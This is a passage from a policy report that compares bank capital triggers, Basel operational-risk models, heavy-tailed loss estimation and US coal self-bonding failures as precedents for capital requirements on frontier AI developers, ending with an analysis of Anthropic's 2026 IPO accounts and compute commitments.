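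Asset growth might have been a better trigger. SVB's assets grew 198% from 2019 to 2021 and Signature's grew 134%, while the median for 19 similar banks was 33%. In 2011, the inspectors general had already called asset growth a clear candidate for a firm standard. A growth trigger would be less useful for frontier developers, since nearly all of them are growing fast, and it would do little to identify which one has the most dangerous model.

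The regulators mainly object that fixed triggers would leave examiners too little room to judge each case. Another objection is that more triggers would bring back the discretion that Congress tried to remove, because deciding whether a bank's management is poor or its loans are too concentrated takes judgment, unlike calculating a leverage ratio. With ten such triggers, a regulator who wants to delay action can usually find one that justifies the delay.

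The history since 1991 supports this second objection. Congress originally required numerical standards for asset quality and earnings, but dropped the requirement in 1994 after complaints about the burden on banks. Regulators then issued broad guidelines and rarely enforced them. Regulators can also move a bank down a category for unsafe practices, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, but between January 2006 and March 2010 only the Comptroller's office did so, and only twice. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Federal Reserve to write rules for early action at large bank groups, using measures beyond capital. The Federal Reserve proposed a rule in 2012 but never finished it.

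In 2024 GAO asked Congress to require triggers other than capital. GAO reported that Congress had not acted by February 2026, and that in August the Federal Reserve was still reviewing when its examiners should escalate a concern.

The FDIC has tried a simpler approach. Since August 2023, its examiners have had to consider enforcement action whenever a bank hasn't corrected a serious concern by the end of an examination cycle, and explain in writing if they decide against it. GAO notes that this rule would have forced them to consider action against Signature in 2019, four years before it failed. The rule doesn't require them to act, but FDIC officials said they planned to make escalation the expected response.

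This trigger measures how long a known problem has gone unfixed, so it doesn't require predicting what will cause the next crisis. A regulator of AI developers could use it without a formula for catastrophic risk. For example, a developer that leaves a serious security flaw unfixed for 90 days could automatically lose permission to train a larger model. Examiners would still have to decide which flaws are serious and whether the developer has fixed them, and a regulator under pressure could be lenient on both.

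## Banks' operational risk models: capital for rare, very large losses

A capital ratio needs an estimate of possible losses for its denominator, whereas a regulator can count how long a security flaw has gone unfixed without estimating what it might cost. Bank regulators have struggled to get such estimates for operational risk, their term for losses from fraud, lawsuits, hacking, failed computer systems and similar causes. These losses are modest in most years, but a very bad year can cost a bank billions, and AI accidents may well follow the same pattern. Under international rules dating from 2004, large banks could use their own models to calculate the capital they needed for operational risk. In 2016 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes the rules for national regulators to adopt, proposed abolishing the models.

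### How the models worked

Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2016) write in *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach* that the term operational risk became popular after 1995, when a trader's hidden bets on Asian markets bankrupted Barings, a British bank. Under the 2004 rules, a bank could hold capital equal to 15% of its average gross income over three years, or apply rates of 12% to 18% to the income of each business line. If its supervisor agreed, it could use its own model instead. The model had to meet a standard of about 99.9% over one year, so losses should exceed the required capital in only one year in 1,000. The EU's 99.5% standard for insurers allows one year in 200.

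The most common type of model worked in four steps:

1. Sort past losses into groups, using eight business lines and seven types of loss.
2. For each group, estimate how many losses occur in a year and how much their sizes vary.
3. Simulate many possible years by drawing a number of losses and a size for each, then adding them up.
4. Find the annual total that only 0.1% of the simulated years exceed.

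A bank needed only five years of its own data, or three when it first adopted the approach, to estimate a loss that occurs once in 1,000 years. It also had to use other banks' losses, experts' scenarios and information about its internal controls. The Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches* did not prescribe a statistical distribution. The committee acknowledged that 99.9% estimates from loss data could be unreliable when extreme losses dominated and the bank had seen few of them. In such cases, it allowed experts' scenarios to count for more. Banks had to check the scenarios against actual losses over time, although a one-in-1,000-year estimate can't be checked this way within a person's career.

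Small differences in the assumptions could greatly change the result. Peters and colleagues calculated the losses of a hypothetical large bank with about 1,000 losses a year, ten of which came from a group that included some very large ones. When they raised the parameter for the spread of that group from 2.5 to 2.8, the bank's average annual loss rose by 43%, from €769 million to €1.1 billion, and the loss at the 99.9% level nearly tripled, from €14.6 billion to €42.0 billion. Five years of data would include only about 50 losses from that group, so an error of 0.3 in estimating the parameter would not be unusual.

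### Capital for Pareto losses

The Pareto distribution is a simple way to describe losses with a heavy tail. Suppose an AI developer loses at least *m* every year, and the chance that its annual loss exceeds some larger amount *x* is:

(*x*/*m*)^(−*a*)

The tail parameter *a* determines how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. If *a* is 2, a loss twice as large is a quarter as likely, and if *a* is 1, it is half as likely. With *m* at $100 million, the chance of losing more than $10 billion in a year is 1 in 10,000 if *a* is 2, but 1 in 100 if *a* is 1.

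Setting the formula above equal to 1 − *q* and solving for *x* gives the value at risk at level *q*:

value at risk = *m* × (1 − *q*)^(−1/*a*)

At 99.5%, 1 − *q* is 0.005. If *a* is 1, the requirement is therefore 200 times $100 million, or $20 billion. A developer with $20 billion of capital would have these ratios:

| *a* | Average annual loss | Required capital (value at risk, 99.5%) | Capital ratio |
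|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $0.2 billion | $1.4 billion | 1,414% |
| 1.2 | $0.6 billion | $8.3 billion | 242% |
| 1 | Infinite | $20 billion | 100% |
| 0.8 | Infinite | $75 billion | 27% |

An infinite average follows from simple arithmetic. If *a* is 1, losses between $100 million and $1 billion contribute $230 million to the average. Losses between $1 billion and $10 billion are ten times as large and a tenth as common, so they also contribute $230 million, as does every further tenfold step, and the sum grows without limit. If *a* is 2, the steps contribute $180 million, $18 million, $1.8 million and so on, which adds up to $200 million. If *a* is below 1, each step contributes more than the one before.

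In practice, the average of past losses never stabilizes, because a loss eventually occurs that outweighs all the earlier ones. An insurer can't calculate a fair premium from such an average. The expected shortfall is also infinite when *a* is 1 or less, since it is an average over the worst cases. It therefore can't be used to set a capital requirement here unless somebody puts an upper limit on the losses, even though it seemed a better measure than value at risk for a single possible disaster.

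### Estimating the tail from 25 events

A regulator would have to estimate *a* from past losses. For a Pareto distribution, the standard method is to take the natural logarithm of *x*/*m* for each loss, average the results and divide 1 by that average. With *n* losses, the standard error of the estimate is about *a*/√*n*. If the regulator estimates from 25 annual losses that *a* is 1, the standard error is about 0.2.

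One standard error either way gives a range for *a* from 0.8 to 1.2, so the developer's capital ratio could be between 27% and 242%. If a law treated the $20 billion requirement as the authorized control level in US insurance, the developer would be above all four action levels at 242% and below all four at 27%, where the regulator must take it over. The true value of *a* would be outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 about a third of the time.

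More data would improve the estimate only slowly. With 400 events, the standard error would fall to 0.05 and the range for the capital ratio would narrow to 76% to 129%, still too wide to show whether the regulator may take control. Chen and Wang (2024) note in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* that analysts usually estimate the tail from roughly the largest 1% to 5% of losses. Getting 25 usable events might therefore require 500 to 2,500 recorded ones.

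A stricter safety standard makes the estimate less reliable. At 99.5%, the requirement for *a* = 0.8 is nine times the requirement for *a* = 1.2. At the 99.9% level that banks had to use, it is almost 18 times as large, at $562 billion compared with $32 billion.

### Evidence from banks and disasters

Banks had far more data than 25 events. *The modelling of operational risk* (Moscadelli, 2004) analysed more than 47,000 losses that 89 banks had reported to a Basel Committee group in 2002. It used a method that models only losses above a high threshold. For a wide range of distributions, such losses approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, and it described the banks' largest losses well. *Implications of Alternative Operational Risk Modeling Techniques* (de Fontnouvelle, Rosengren and Jordan) also found that a Pareto-type distribution could describe the losses in most business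 lines.

Chen and Wang report that Moscadelli's estimates of *a* ranged from 0.7 to 1.2 across eight business lines. Six were below 1, but only two of those significantly so at the 95% level. For most business lines, then, it was unclear from the data whether the average loss was finite.

Chen and Wang also collected estimates of *a* for other kinds of losses:

| Losses | Estimated *a* |
|---|---|
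| Cyber incidents | 0.6–0.7 |
| Nuclear power accidents | 0.6–0.7 |
| Earthquakes | 0.6–1.5 |
| Fighting wildfires in Alberta | about 0.85 |

None of these figures is an estimate for AI. But an AI catastrophe might well be a cyberattack, so a regulator could hardly rule out a value below 1.

### When pooling makes things worse

Insurance normally works because a group's total losses are more predictable than any member's. In *Infinite Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk*, Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin (2006) questioned whether banks could rely on this predictability when their loss data were extremely heavy-tailed. If even one business line has an infinite average loss, the whole bank does too.

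Suppose four developers face independent losses with an *a* of 0.8, so that each needs $75 billion alone, and they agree to split every loss equally. One member's loss must now reach $300 billion before it costs each of them $75 billion. A $300 billion loss is only about three times as rare as a $75 billion one, and any of the four could cause it, so each developer's chance of having to pay $75 billion rises by about a third. If *a* were 2, a loss four times as large would be 16 times as rare, and sharing would lower that chance for every member.

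With *a* at 2, the four developers need $5.7 billion of capital in total if they stay separate and about $3.5 billion if they pool their risks. With *a* at 0.8, they need about $300 billion separately and $430 billion together. Chen and Wang report that for independent Pareto losses with *a* at or below 1, pooling never reduces the value at risk at any percentile. In a model they describe, companies with such risks may swap them but don't share them. The companies can still gain by passing losses to outside investors who have no such risks of their own and can tolerate more risk.

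This is a problem for the companies in the pool, but less so for the victims of a single accident. Four developers with $20 billion each could pay those victims $80 billion, compared with $20 billion from one developer. A pool can therefore help compensate victims even though it doesn't reduce the capital its members need.

### Limits on the loss

No real loss is infinite, because there is only so much money in the world, and a legislature could also cap developers' liability. Chen and Wang accept that losses have a limit, but defend infinite-mean models because they often fit the data better and because results may vary or mislead once an analyst imposes a bound.

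In the example, any upper limit makes the expected shortfall finite. But the size of the limit then largely determines the answer. For a developer with $20 billion of capital, the expected shortfall at 99% gives these results, with the estimated costs of Hurricane Katrina and the coronavirus pandemic as the two higher limits:

| Upper limit on the loss | Required capital, *a* = 1 | Ratio | Required capital, *a* = 0.8 | Ratio |
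|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 billion | 200% | $10 billion | 200% |
| $125 billion | $35 billion | 57% | $82 billion | 24% |
| $16 trillion | $84 billion | 24% | $423 billion | 5% |

Even if everyone agreed that *a* is 1, the developer could have twice the capital it needs or only a quarter of it, depending on what counts as the worst case. Value at risk is less sensitive to that choice. With *a* at 1, any limit above $20 billion gives the same 99.5% requirement, because the requirement doesn't depend on the size of losses beyond that percentile.

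A legal cap at least gives regulators a definite number. If a statute limited liability to $10 billion, a developer with $20 billion in capital would clearly hold enough, but the victims of a $125 billion disaster would bear $115 billion of the loss themselves. Limiting the loss used in the formula to what the company can pay would be even worse. The developer can't lose more than its $20 billion, so its required capital could never exceed its actual capital. Its ratio could then never fall below 100%, and the formula would treat even a judgment-proof company as adequately capitalised.

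Limits can also restore the benefits of pooling, though perhaps only for large groups. Chen and Wang describe a model with bounded losses in which sharing a few risks is worse than sharing none, but sharing many is better. Insurers may then stay out of a pool that would benefit them if enough others joined. There may be too few frontier developers for pooling to help them.

### Why the Basel Committee gave up on the models

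The simple income-based rules also had serious problems. In 2014 the committee observed that their capital requirements had stayed flat or fallen during and after the financial crisis, although operational losses had become more frequent and severe. Such a rule requires less capital when a bank's income falls, even if its risks are as large as before.

The committee first looked for a better simple formula, then came to oppose the models too. Its secretary general told Risk.net there was broad agreement that the modelling approach "has not worked as intended" (*Basel Committee to consult on scrapping op risk modelling*). In March 2016, the Basel Committee (2016) proposed removing the models because they were "unduly complex", produced excessive variation between banks and left some banks with too little capital. Banks' modelling practices varied so widely that their results were hard to compare,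 and the Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) adds that the models had eroded confidence in banks' risk-weighted capital ratios in general.

That last problem would be worse for AI developers, because catastrophic risk could make up most of a developer's required capital, while operational risk was one of several charges for a bank.

The final rules came out in December 2017, and the standards that replaced the models took effect in January 2023, according to the Basel Committee's *Definitions and application*. Its *Standardised approach* measures a bank's size by a "business indicator", which combines several kinds of income and expense over three years. The base requirement is 12% of the first €1 billion of the indicator, 15% of the next €29 billion and 18% of anything above that. A bank with an indicator of €10 billion has a base requirement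 of €1.47 billion.

The committee then adjusts this amount for past losses, using the multiplier

ln(*e* − 1 + (*L*/*B*)^0.8)

where *B* is the base requirement and *L* is 15 times the bank's average annual operational losses over the past ten years. If the bank has lost €98 million a year on average, *L* is also €1.47 billion and the multiplier is 1. If it then has an additional loss of €5 billion, *L* rises by €7.5 billion and the multiplier rises to 1.79. The bank must now hold €2.6 billion, but it has already lost the €5 billion.

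For a bank with no losses, the multiplier would be 0.54. Under the same formula, an AI developer that had never caused a catastrophe would have its capital requirement reduced by almost half, however dangerous its newest model was. Regulators may leave out past losses by setting the multiplier to 1 for every bank. ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker* shows that Australia does this, while Canada includes past losses.

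Peters and colleagues opposed the change. They tested the 2016 draft, which multiplied losses above €100 million by 19, on simulated banks whose size and risks stayed the same for 1,000 years. A bank's requirement could more than double from one year to the next through bad luck alone, and could be more than twice that of another bank with identical risks. The final version multiplies every loss by 15, which probably makes it steadier. Peters and colleagues wanted to keep the models and standardise how banks built them, because one formula can't reflect what a bank knows about its own business. Standardisation would have made the results easier to compare but would not have supplied the missing data on extreme losses.

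### A percentile, a formula or a scenario

Besides estimating a percentile with a model, a regulator can set required capital by a formula based on size or by a fixed scenario. The same developer with $20 billion of capital could get very different ratios from the three methods. The formula and the scenario here are invented:

| Method | Required capital | Capital ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% value at risk from a model, with *a* between 0.8 and 1.2 | $8–75 billion | 27–242% |
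| 15% of $40 billion spent on computing power | $6 billion | 333% |
| Cost of a specified $50 billion accident | $50 billion | 40% |

A percentile is the only one of these that is meant to measure how likely the company is to run out of money. It can also reward precautions, if the model captures them. But a developer below an action level could find competent statisticians to support a value of *a* that put it back above that level. The banks' experience suggests that supervisors would struggle to settle the argument, even with thousands of losses on record.

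A size-based formula is much harder to dispute, since an accountant can check computing expenses. But a careful developer and a careless one would need the same capital if they spent the same amount, so a company could cut its requirement by becoming smaller or more efficient, but not by becoming safer. Income would be an even worse measure of size, because a developer can train a dangerous model long before it has many customers. A size-based formula therefore seems more useful as a backstop, like the banks' leverage ratio, than as the main requirement.

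With a fixed scenario, the regulator specifies an accident and requires enough capital to pay for it. Nobody has to estimate the accident's probability, so the ratio doesn't depend on *a*. The regulator still has to choose the accident, and there is no more scientific basis for $50 billion than for $20 billion or $100 billion. But a legislature can debate that choice more easily than it could debate a tail parameter. The regulator can also adjust the requirement for risk before a loss by specifying a costlier accident for developers with more dangerous models. For action levels, this seems the most promising of the three methods, although companies may prepare for the specified accident and neglect others.

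The Federal Reserve already sets part of large banks' required capital this way. In its stress tests, it specifies a severe recession and estimates how much each bank would lose. On September 30, 2026, it voted 6–1 to seek public comment on its scenarios and models every year and to average results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Public comment can expose a badly designed scenario, but it also lets banks regularly argue for a milder one.

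Averaging reduces sudden jumps in the requirement, which is useful when the jumps come from noise. For AI, though, a jump might be something the regulator needs to see. If a new model raised the cost of a developer's scenario from $20 billion to $60 billion, an averaged requirement would be only $40 billion in the first year.

### The US proposal of March 2026

The largest US banks still have to model their operational risk, years after the Basel Committee dropped such models. They calculate their capital ratios with and without internal models, and the lower ratio determines whether they meet minimum capital requirements and whether they are subject to prompt corrective action. A 2023 proposal would have replaced the models with a standard formula, but it failed after opposition from Congress, the banking industry and some Federal Reserve governors.

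On March 19, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Comptroller's office again proposed changes to bank capital requirements. Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026) describes a "non-modeled approach" to operational risk, which would be compulsory for the most systemically important US banks and for others with at least $700 billion of assets or very large international business. The requirement would depend on three-year averages of figures from a bank's financial statements. Unlike the 2023 proposal, it would have no multiplier for past losses, though operational losses would be one of the inputs.

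Companies and regulators can argue over the details of a size-based formula too. For investment management and some other services, the agencies would reduce the income and expenses counted in the formula by 70%, because these activities have historically had lower operational risk, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Bank Regulatory Capital* (2026). When losses are heavy-tailed, a history of low losses is weak evidence of low risk. Banks could also subtract expenses from income for some services but not for credit card fees, which Mayer Brown criticises.

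On its own, the proposal would raise the capital required for operational and market risk. The agencies expected lower capital requirements from the stress tests to largely offset this increase. Comments closed on June 18. On December 1, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, testified that the Fed expected to finalise the rules shortly, but she gave no date, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

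## US coal companies: balance-sheet tests for clean-up costs

The cost of restoring a coal mine is much easier to estimate than the cost of a catastrophe, since engineers can calculate it from the mining plan. Even so, US regulators nearly lost much of the clean-up money promised by Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, three large coal companies that went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. Roughly $2 billion of those promises were backed only by the companies' own finances. The rule that allowed this is a close precedent for AI developers because it applied balance-sheet tests to ordinary companies that could leave others to pay for their damage.

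### The tests and the deadline

The Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977 requires mine operators to restore the land after mining, for example by regrading and replanting it. An operator must guarantee the cost before it gets a permit. It can pay a surety company to promise the money, or deposit collateral such as cash. States may also accept a self-bond, which is the operator's own promise to pay.

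The tests for self-bonding are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Bond and Insurance Requirements for Surface Coal Mining and Reclamation Operations* (2018). The operator, or a company that guarantees its promise, must have been in business for five years and meet one of these standards:

- a credit rating of A or higher on its most recent bonds
- tangible net worth of at least $10 million, total liabilities of no more than 2.5 times net worth, and current assets of at least 1.2 times current liabilities
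- fixed assets in the United States of at least $20 million, with the same two ratios.

Tangible net worth is a company's capital excluding items such as goodwill and patents. Current assets are cash and other assets the company expects to turn into cash or use up within about a year, and current liabilities are debts due in that time. A company's self-bonds also can't exceed 25% of its tangible net worth in the United States.

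A company that stops meeting these conditions must tell the regulator immediately and post another kind of bond within 90 days. If it doesn't, the rule seems to let the regulator give it up to 90 more days, after which the company must stop mining and begin restoring the land.

Suppose a company has $2 billion of tangible net worth, $4 billion of liabilities and $450 million of self-bonds. Its self-bonding limit is $500 million. If it loses $300 million, its liabilities are still only 2.4 times its net worth, but its limit falls with its net worth to $425 million. The company is then $25 million over the limit, and the rule requires a new bond for the full $450 million. The coal rule has a single threshold, and crossing it triggers a very expensive requirement, whereas an insurer that falls just below its first action level only has to write a plan.

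The federal Office of Surface Mining Reclamation and Enforcement (OSMRE), which oversees the states' programmes, explained its reasoning in *Bond and Insurance Requirements for Surface Coal Mining and Reclamation Operations* (1983). It took the two ratios from a federal study of bankrupt and surviving firms, then adjusted them to coal industry averages. It expected regulators to be able to spot trouble from the ratios while a company was still strong enough to buy a bond elsewhere. It also wanted tests that states could apply without hiring financial analysts.

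An earlier version of the rule had limited self-bonds to a sixth of net worth and required a mortgage or other security. OSMRE dropped the security requirement, although it knew that a state would probably be an unsecured creditor in a bankruptcy and that taxpayers might have to pay. It considered the risk small enough to be justified by the savings for operators. One objector pointed to the Blue Coal Company, which had gone bankrupt but would probably have passed the new tests.

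### Alpha Natural Resources in Wyoming

Alpha had self-bonded $411 million for two open-pit mines in Wyoming. Its self-bonds totaled about $676 million, mostly in Wyoming and West Virginia, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *U.S. Agrees to Clean-up Deal with Alpha Natural Resources*. It therefore needed at least $2.7 billion of tangible net worth to stay within the 25% limit.

In February 2015 Alpha alerted West Virginia to a possible shortfall (Insurance Journal, 2015). Wyoming warned the company in April and concluded in late May, from Alpha's 2014 accounts, that it no longer qualified to self-bond. The state gave Alpha 90 days to find another form of cover (Wyoming Public Media, 2015). Alpha disputed the calculation. Its shares were trading at about 53 cents, and it had already warned that the cost of surety bonds could weaken its balance sheet (Insurance Journal, *Alpha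 Mining Faces Surety Bond Challenge Due to Finances*, 2015). In August it filed for bankruptcy without replacing the self-bond.

Wyoming could have ordered Alpha's mines to stop, but it let them continue without a valid bond because it decided the company was more likely to restore the land if it kept mining. According to GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), the state agreed not to enforce the self-bonding rule until Alpha had reorganised its debts. In return, it got a claim to $61 million ahead of other creditors if the company went into liquidation. That was 15% of the clean-up cost, and the state would have had to seek the other $350 million in bankruptcy court.

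Federal officials objected, and in February 2016 Wyoming replied that Alpha would have to cover the full sum if it emerged from bankruptcy, according to Inside Energy's *DEQ to feds alleged coal cleanup violation has been corrected* (2016). OSMRE later found that the state had failed to require adequate bonding. A Wyoming regulator called this finding political and erroneous, the Associated Press reported in *Wyoming Says Coal Bonding Ruling is Political*.

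The settlement nevertheless produced a bond, which replaced Alpha's Wyoming self-bond about 17 months after the state's order. The rule allowed 90 days. The US government agreed to a clean-up deal that let Alpha leave bankruptcy, despite doubts that the company could fund $400 million of commitments. West Virginia reached a separate agreement worth more than $300 million, with significant funding from Alpha and its secured creditors, according to West Virginia DEP's *DEP Reaches Agreement in Principle with Alpha Natural Resources*.

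### Arch and Peabody

Wyoming reapproved Arch for self-bonding in September 2015, four months before the company filed for bankruptcy (American Geosciences Institute 2016). Peabody had $728 million of self-bonds in Wyoming before its bankruptcy, according to the News Letter Journal's *Board supports tighter rules self bonding*.

Estimates of the three companies' combined self-bonds vary. GAO cites a federal figure of about $2 billion, WQBE's *Alpha Natural Resources Bankruptcy Plan Hits a Snag* gives $2.3 billion across five states, and the American Geosciences Institute puts them at roughly two-thirds of a national total of $3.8 billion.

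### Why the trigger failed

The companies were required to post a new bond when they could least afford one. A surety might charge a healthy company 1.5% a year, or about $6 million for a $411 million bond. But if the company has just failed a solvency test, the surety may want collateral for the whole amount, which the company probably can't spare.

Enforcing the rule could also make the loss more likely. An order to stop mining cuts off the income that would pay for restoring the land, and could push the company into bankruptcy. Some of the officials and groups that GAO interviewed said regulators may be reluctant to demand a replacement for this reason. A company that expects this has less reason to buy a bond early, while it still can. Because the whole coal market was falling, regulators also had to worry about several companies at once, much like insurance supervisors facing forced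 selling after a crash.

OSMRE acknowledged in the Federal Register's *Petition To Initiate Rulemaking* (2016) that some companies had passed the tests just months before bankruptcy, partly by submitting year-old figures. In other cases, the figures arrived too late for a regulator to act.

The tests could also miss the weakest part of a corporate group. Suppose a subsidiary has mines worth $2 billion and no debts of its own, while its parent owes banks $5 billion. The subsidiary can pass the tests and self-bond $500 million. But if the parent has pledged the mines to its banks, the banks get paid first, and there may be nothing left for the state. Campaign groups led by the Western Organization of Resource Councils (2016) complained about such pledges and urged regulators to consider the finances of the ultimate parent. OSMRE found that companies had used the same few assets as collateral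 for several obligations, which in some cases totaled far more than the assets were worth.

Even the 25% limit was hard to enforce, because a state might not know about a company's self-bonds in other states. A company with a net worth of $1 billion could self-bond $250 million in each of three states, and each state would conclude that the company was within the limit.

An AI developer that failed a capital test would face a similar demand for money at a bad time. But its regulator could start by stopping the next training run, which would save the developer money and leave the income from its existing models intact, at least for a while. Coal regulators lack this option because stopping a mine cuts off its revenue. Investors in the AI developer might still withdraw, since much of its value depends on future models. Even so, a rule that restricts new risks before demanding cash seems less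 likely to cause the failure it is meant to prevent.

### The case for self-bonding

Self-bonding saved financially sound companies the cost of surety premiums. At the assumed price of 1.5%, replacing all $3.8 billion of self-bonds would have cost the industry about $57 million a year. But part of that saving was a cost shifted to the states, which bore the risk of default for free, whereas a surety's premium includes a charge for it.

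Supporters can point out that the feared losses mostly didn't happen. Opponents of a stricter rule told OSMRE that even the bankrupt companies had kept meeting their restoration obligations. According to a federal review that GAO cites, all three had completed their reorganisation plans by October 2017 and had replaced their self-bonds or were expected to. Contura, which took over Alpha's Wyoming mines, also had to provide for their restoration. In 2019 a state council rejected a challenge to Contura's permit renewal and bond, according to Wyoming DEQ's *DEQ meeting reclamation and bonding responsibilities* (2019).

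This is a fair defence of Wyoming's decision to wait. If the state had closed Alpha's mines in 2015, it might have recovered much less than $411 million. But the good outcome depended on creditors and buyers who thought the mines were still worth running. An AI developer might find no such buyers after a catastrophe, leaving no successor to take on its obligations.

Self-bonding also saved little money for the companies that were strong enough to do it safely. In 2018, the Western Organization of Resource Councils argued that surety bonds were fairly cheap and that the remaining self-bonded companies had good enough credit to buy them (Climate Home News' *US agency calls for ban on controversial coal mine ‘self-bonds’*). The federal Bureau of Land Management had used similar reasoning in 2001, when it banned self-bonds for hardrock mines, which produce metals such as copper and gold.

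OSMRE noted in 2016 that self-bonding also gives a company less reason to finish restoring the land. With a surety bond, the company would pay fees or have collateral locked up until the work was done.

### GAO's findings on other kinds of bond

In 2017, regulators held $10.2 billion of guarantees for coal mines. Surety bonds made up 76%, collateral 12% and self-bonds 12%. GAO recommended that Congress abolish self-bonding, which federal rules allowed for coal mining but for none of the other mining and energy activities GAO had reviewed.

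Other bonds can fall short too. Between July 2007 and June 2016, operators forfeited more than 450 bonds to regulators because they hadn't restored the land. Outside states' pooled schemes, the money was enough in 52% of cases and too little in 22%. Regulators didn't yet know about the rest. Sureties can also fail. After one went bankrupt or became insolvent, Alabama had collected only $127,000 of $760,000 by May 2017.

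Some shortfalls arise because regulators are not allowed to approve a mine that they expect to cause long-term water pollution, and the original bond therefore includes nothing for treating it. If pollution appears anyway, the regulator has to ask for more money late in the mine's life, when the operator may not have it. A capital rule for AI could easily repeat this mistake if a regulator licenses only models that it considers safe and then sets the required capital without counting the harms it has ruled out. The capital would then not cover the accidents that matter most.

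### Rule changes after the bankruptcies

In August 2016 OSMRE advised states to stop accepting new self-bonds, and in September it announced that it would rewrite its self-bonding rule. More than 99% of the 117,191 comments it had received supported a change. But in October 2017 the Interior Department said it was reconsidering whether the change was needed, and OSMRE withdrew its advice to the states. A 2024 bill to abolish self-bonding never left committee, and GAO reported that Congress had not acted by February 2026.

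That month, OSMRE also issued a rule restoring its 2020 process for ten-day notices, the formal warnings it had sent Wyoming about Alpha and Arch (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *OSMRE Finalized Rule Reverting Ten-Day Notice Process to 2020 Framework*, 2026). The agency says the change will reduce federal interference and let states respond faster. Critics quoted in E&E News' *Interior nixes Biden-era mine safety rule* expect it to make federal help harder for whistleblowers to get.

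Some states acted on their own. Virginia stopped accepting self-bonds. North Dakota created a trust that uses pledged private assets to meet bond obligations (Federal Register, 2026).

Wyoming kept self-bonding but tightened its rules in 2019. Only the ultimate parent company can now self-bond, and the state looks at its credit rating instead of balance-sheet ratios. Depending on the rating, self-bonds can cover at most 75%, 70% or 50% of the clean-up cost (Wyoming DEQ 2019). If that cost is $400 million, a company in the top tier would need at least $100 million of other cover while it is still healthy. A downgrade to the middle tier would require $20 million more, and a further downgrade another $80 million. These steps are much easier to meet than a sudden demand for $400 million. But a company that then lost its eligibility would still have to find the last $200 million.

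The mining industry objected to using credit ratings. Phil Dinsmoor, who worked for Peabody and sat on the state's advisory board, complained that a rating also reflects the outlook for the whole coal industry. He said Peabody was financially healthier than ever but would not qualify. However, a rating that reflected the industry's outlook might have given earlier warning in 2015 than the previous year's accounts.

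Better guarantees haven't ensured that companies restore the land on time. In November 2026, *Hundreds of nonoperating Appalachian coal mines sit uncleaned* (Ward, 2026) reported on a new GAO review of mines that had produced no coal for years but whose operators still hadn't cleaned them up as the law requires.

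## Anthropic's 2026 accounts: can a capital ratio be computed?

A regulator of AI developers could now look at one frontier developer's accounts, though it would have no engineer's estimate like the one for a coal mine. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed a registration statement on October 26, 2026, so that it could sell shares to the public. The figures in it and in later amendments are enough to compute a rough capital ratio. Depending on the definitions used, Anthropic can be above all four US action levels or below all of them on the same date.

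### Cash, revenue and losses

Anthropic held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). More than half came from a $65 billion funding round in May. At the end of 2025 it had only $20.28 billion, according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026).

On November 18, Anthropic (2026) priced its IPO at $83 a share and sold 956 million shares, raising about $79.4 billion before fees. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) gives a total of $81.3 billion, which includes about $2 billion for existing shareholders who sold some of their shares. The offer price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026), up from $965 billion in May (Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at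 $83 a share, above planned range* (2026)).

Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $17.0 billion in the third quarter. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the loss mainly to $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts.

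The company also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year. Nearly all of it came from notes that investors could convert into shares. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules required the company to record the increase as a loss even though no money left the company.

### What the compute commitments include

Press reports have given very different figures for what Anthropic has promised to spend on computing power, because they counted different contracts at different dates:

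| Amount | Source document | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | Confidential draft, reported in September | Contracts with six partners |
| $630 billion | Filing of October 26 | Seven contracts for computing services and equipment leases |
| $441 billion | Filing of October 26 | The 70% of that $630 billion that Anthropic can't cancel |
| $895.4 billion | Amendment of November 2 | All purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after September 30 |
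| $900.9 billion | Amendment of November 10 | An update of the $895.4 billion |

According to Almazora's breakdown of the $518 billion, Anthropic owes at least $111.1 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31.4 billion to Microsoft, plus about $161.2 billion for equipment leases related to the chipmaker Broadcom. These add up to $413.7 billion, which matches the roughly 80% that Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. The rest is up to $84.5 billion for xAI, most of which Anthropic can cancel with 90 days' notice, and more than $20 billion of capacity from the chipmaker AMD.

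When the payments are due matters at least as much as their total. Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion is due before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Four times the third quarter's revenue is $68 billion, less than the $70.7 billion due in those twelve months, so Anthropic needs its revenue to keep growing just to pay for computing power.

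Accountants generally record such a commitment as a debt only when the supplier delivers the service or the lease begins, so most of the $900.9 billion does not reduce reported capital. The US insurance formula's 1% factor for such commitments would add only about $9 billion to required capital.

### Three ways to measure capital

Liquid assets, meaning cash and investments that a company can sell quickly, are the easiest to count. Adding the $79.4 billion from the share sale to the earlier $122 billion gives about $200 billion, ignoring fees and anything Anthropic has earned or spent since midyear. The banks that managed the sale had an option to buy another 147 million shares, worth $12.2 billion at the offer price, and the company had planned a separate $26 billion placement. Together these could bring the total to almost $240 billion.

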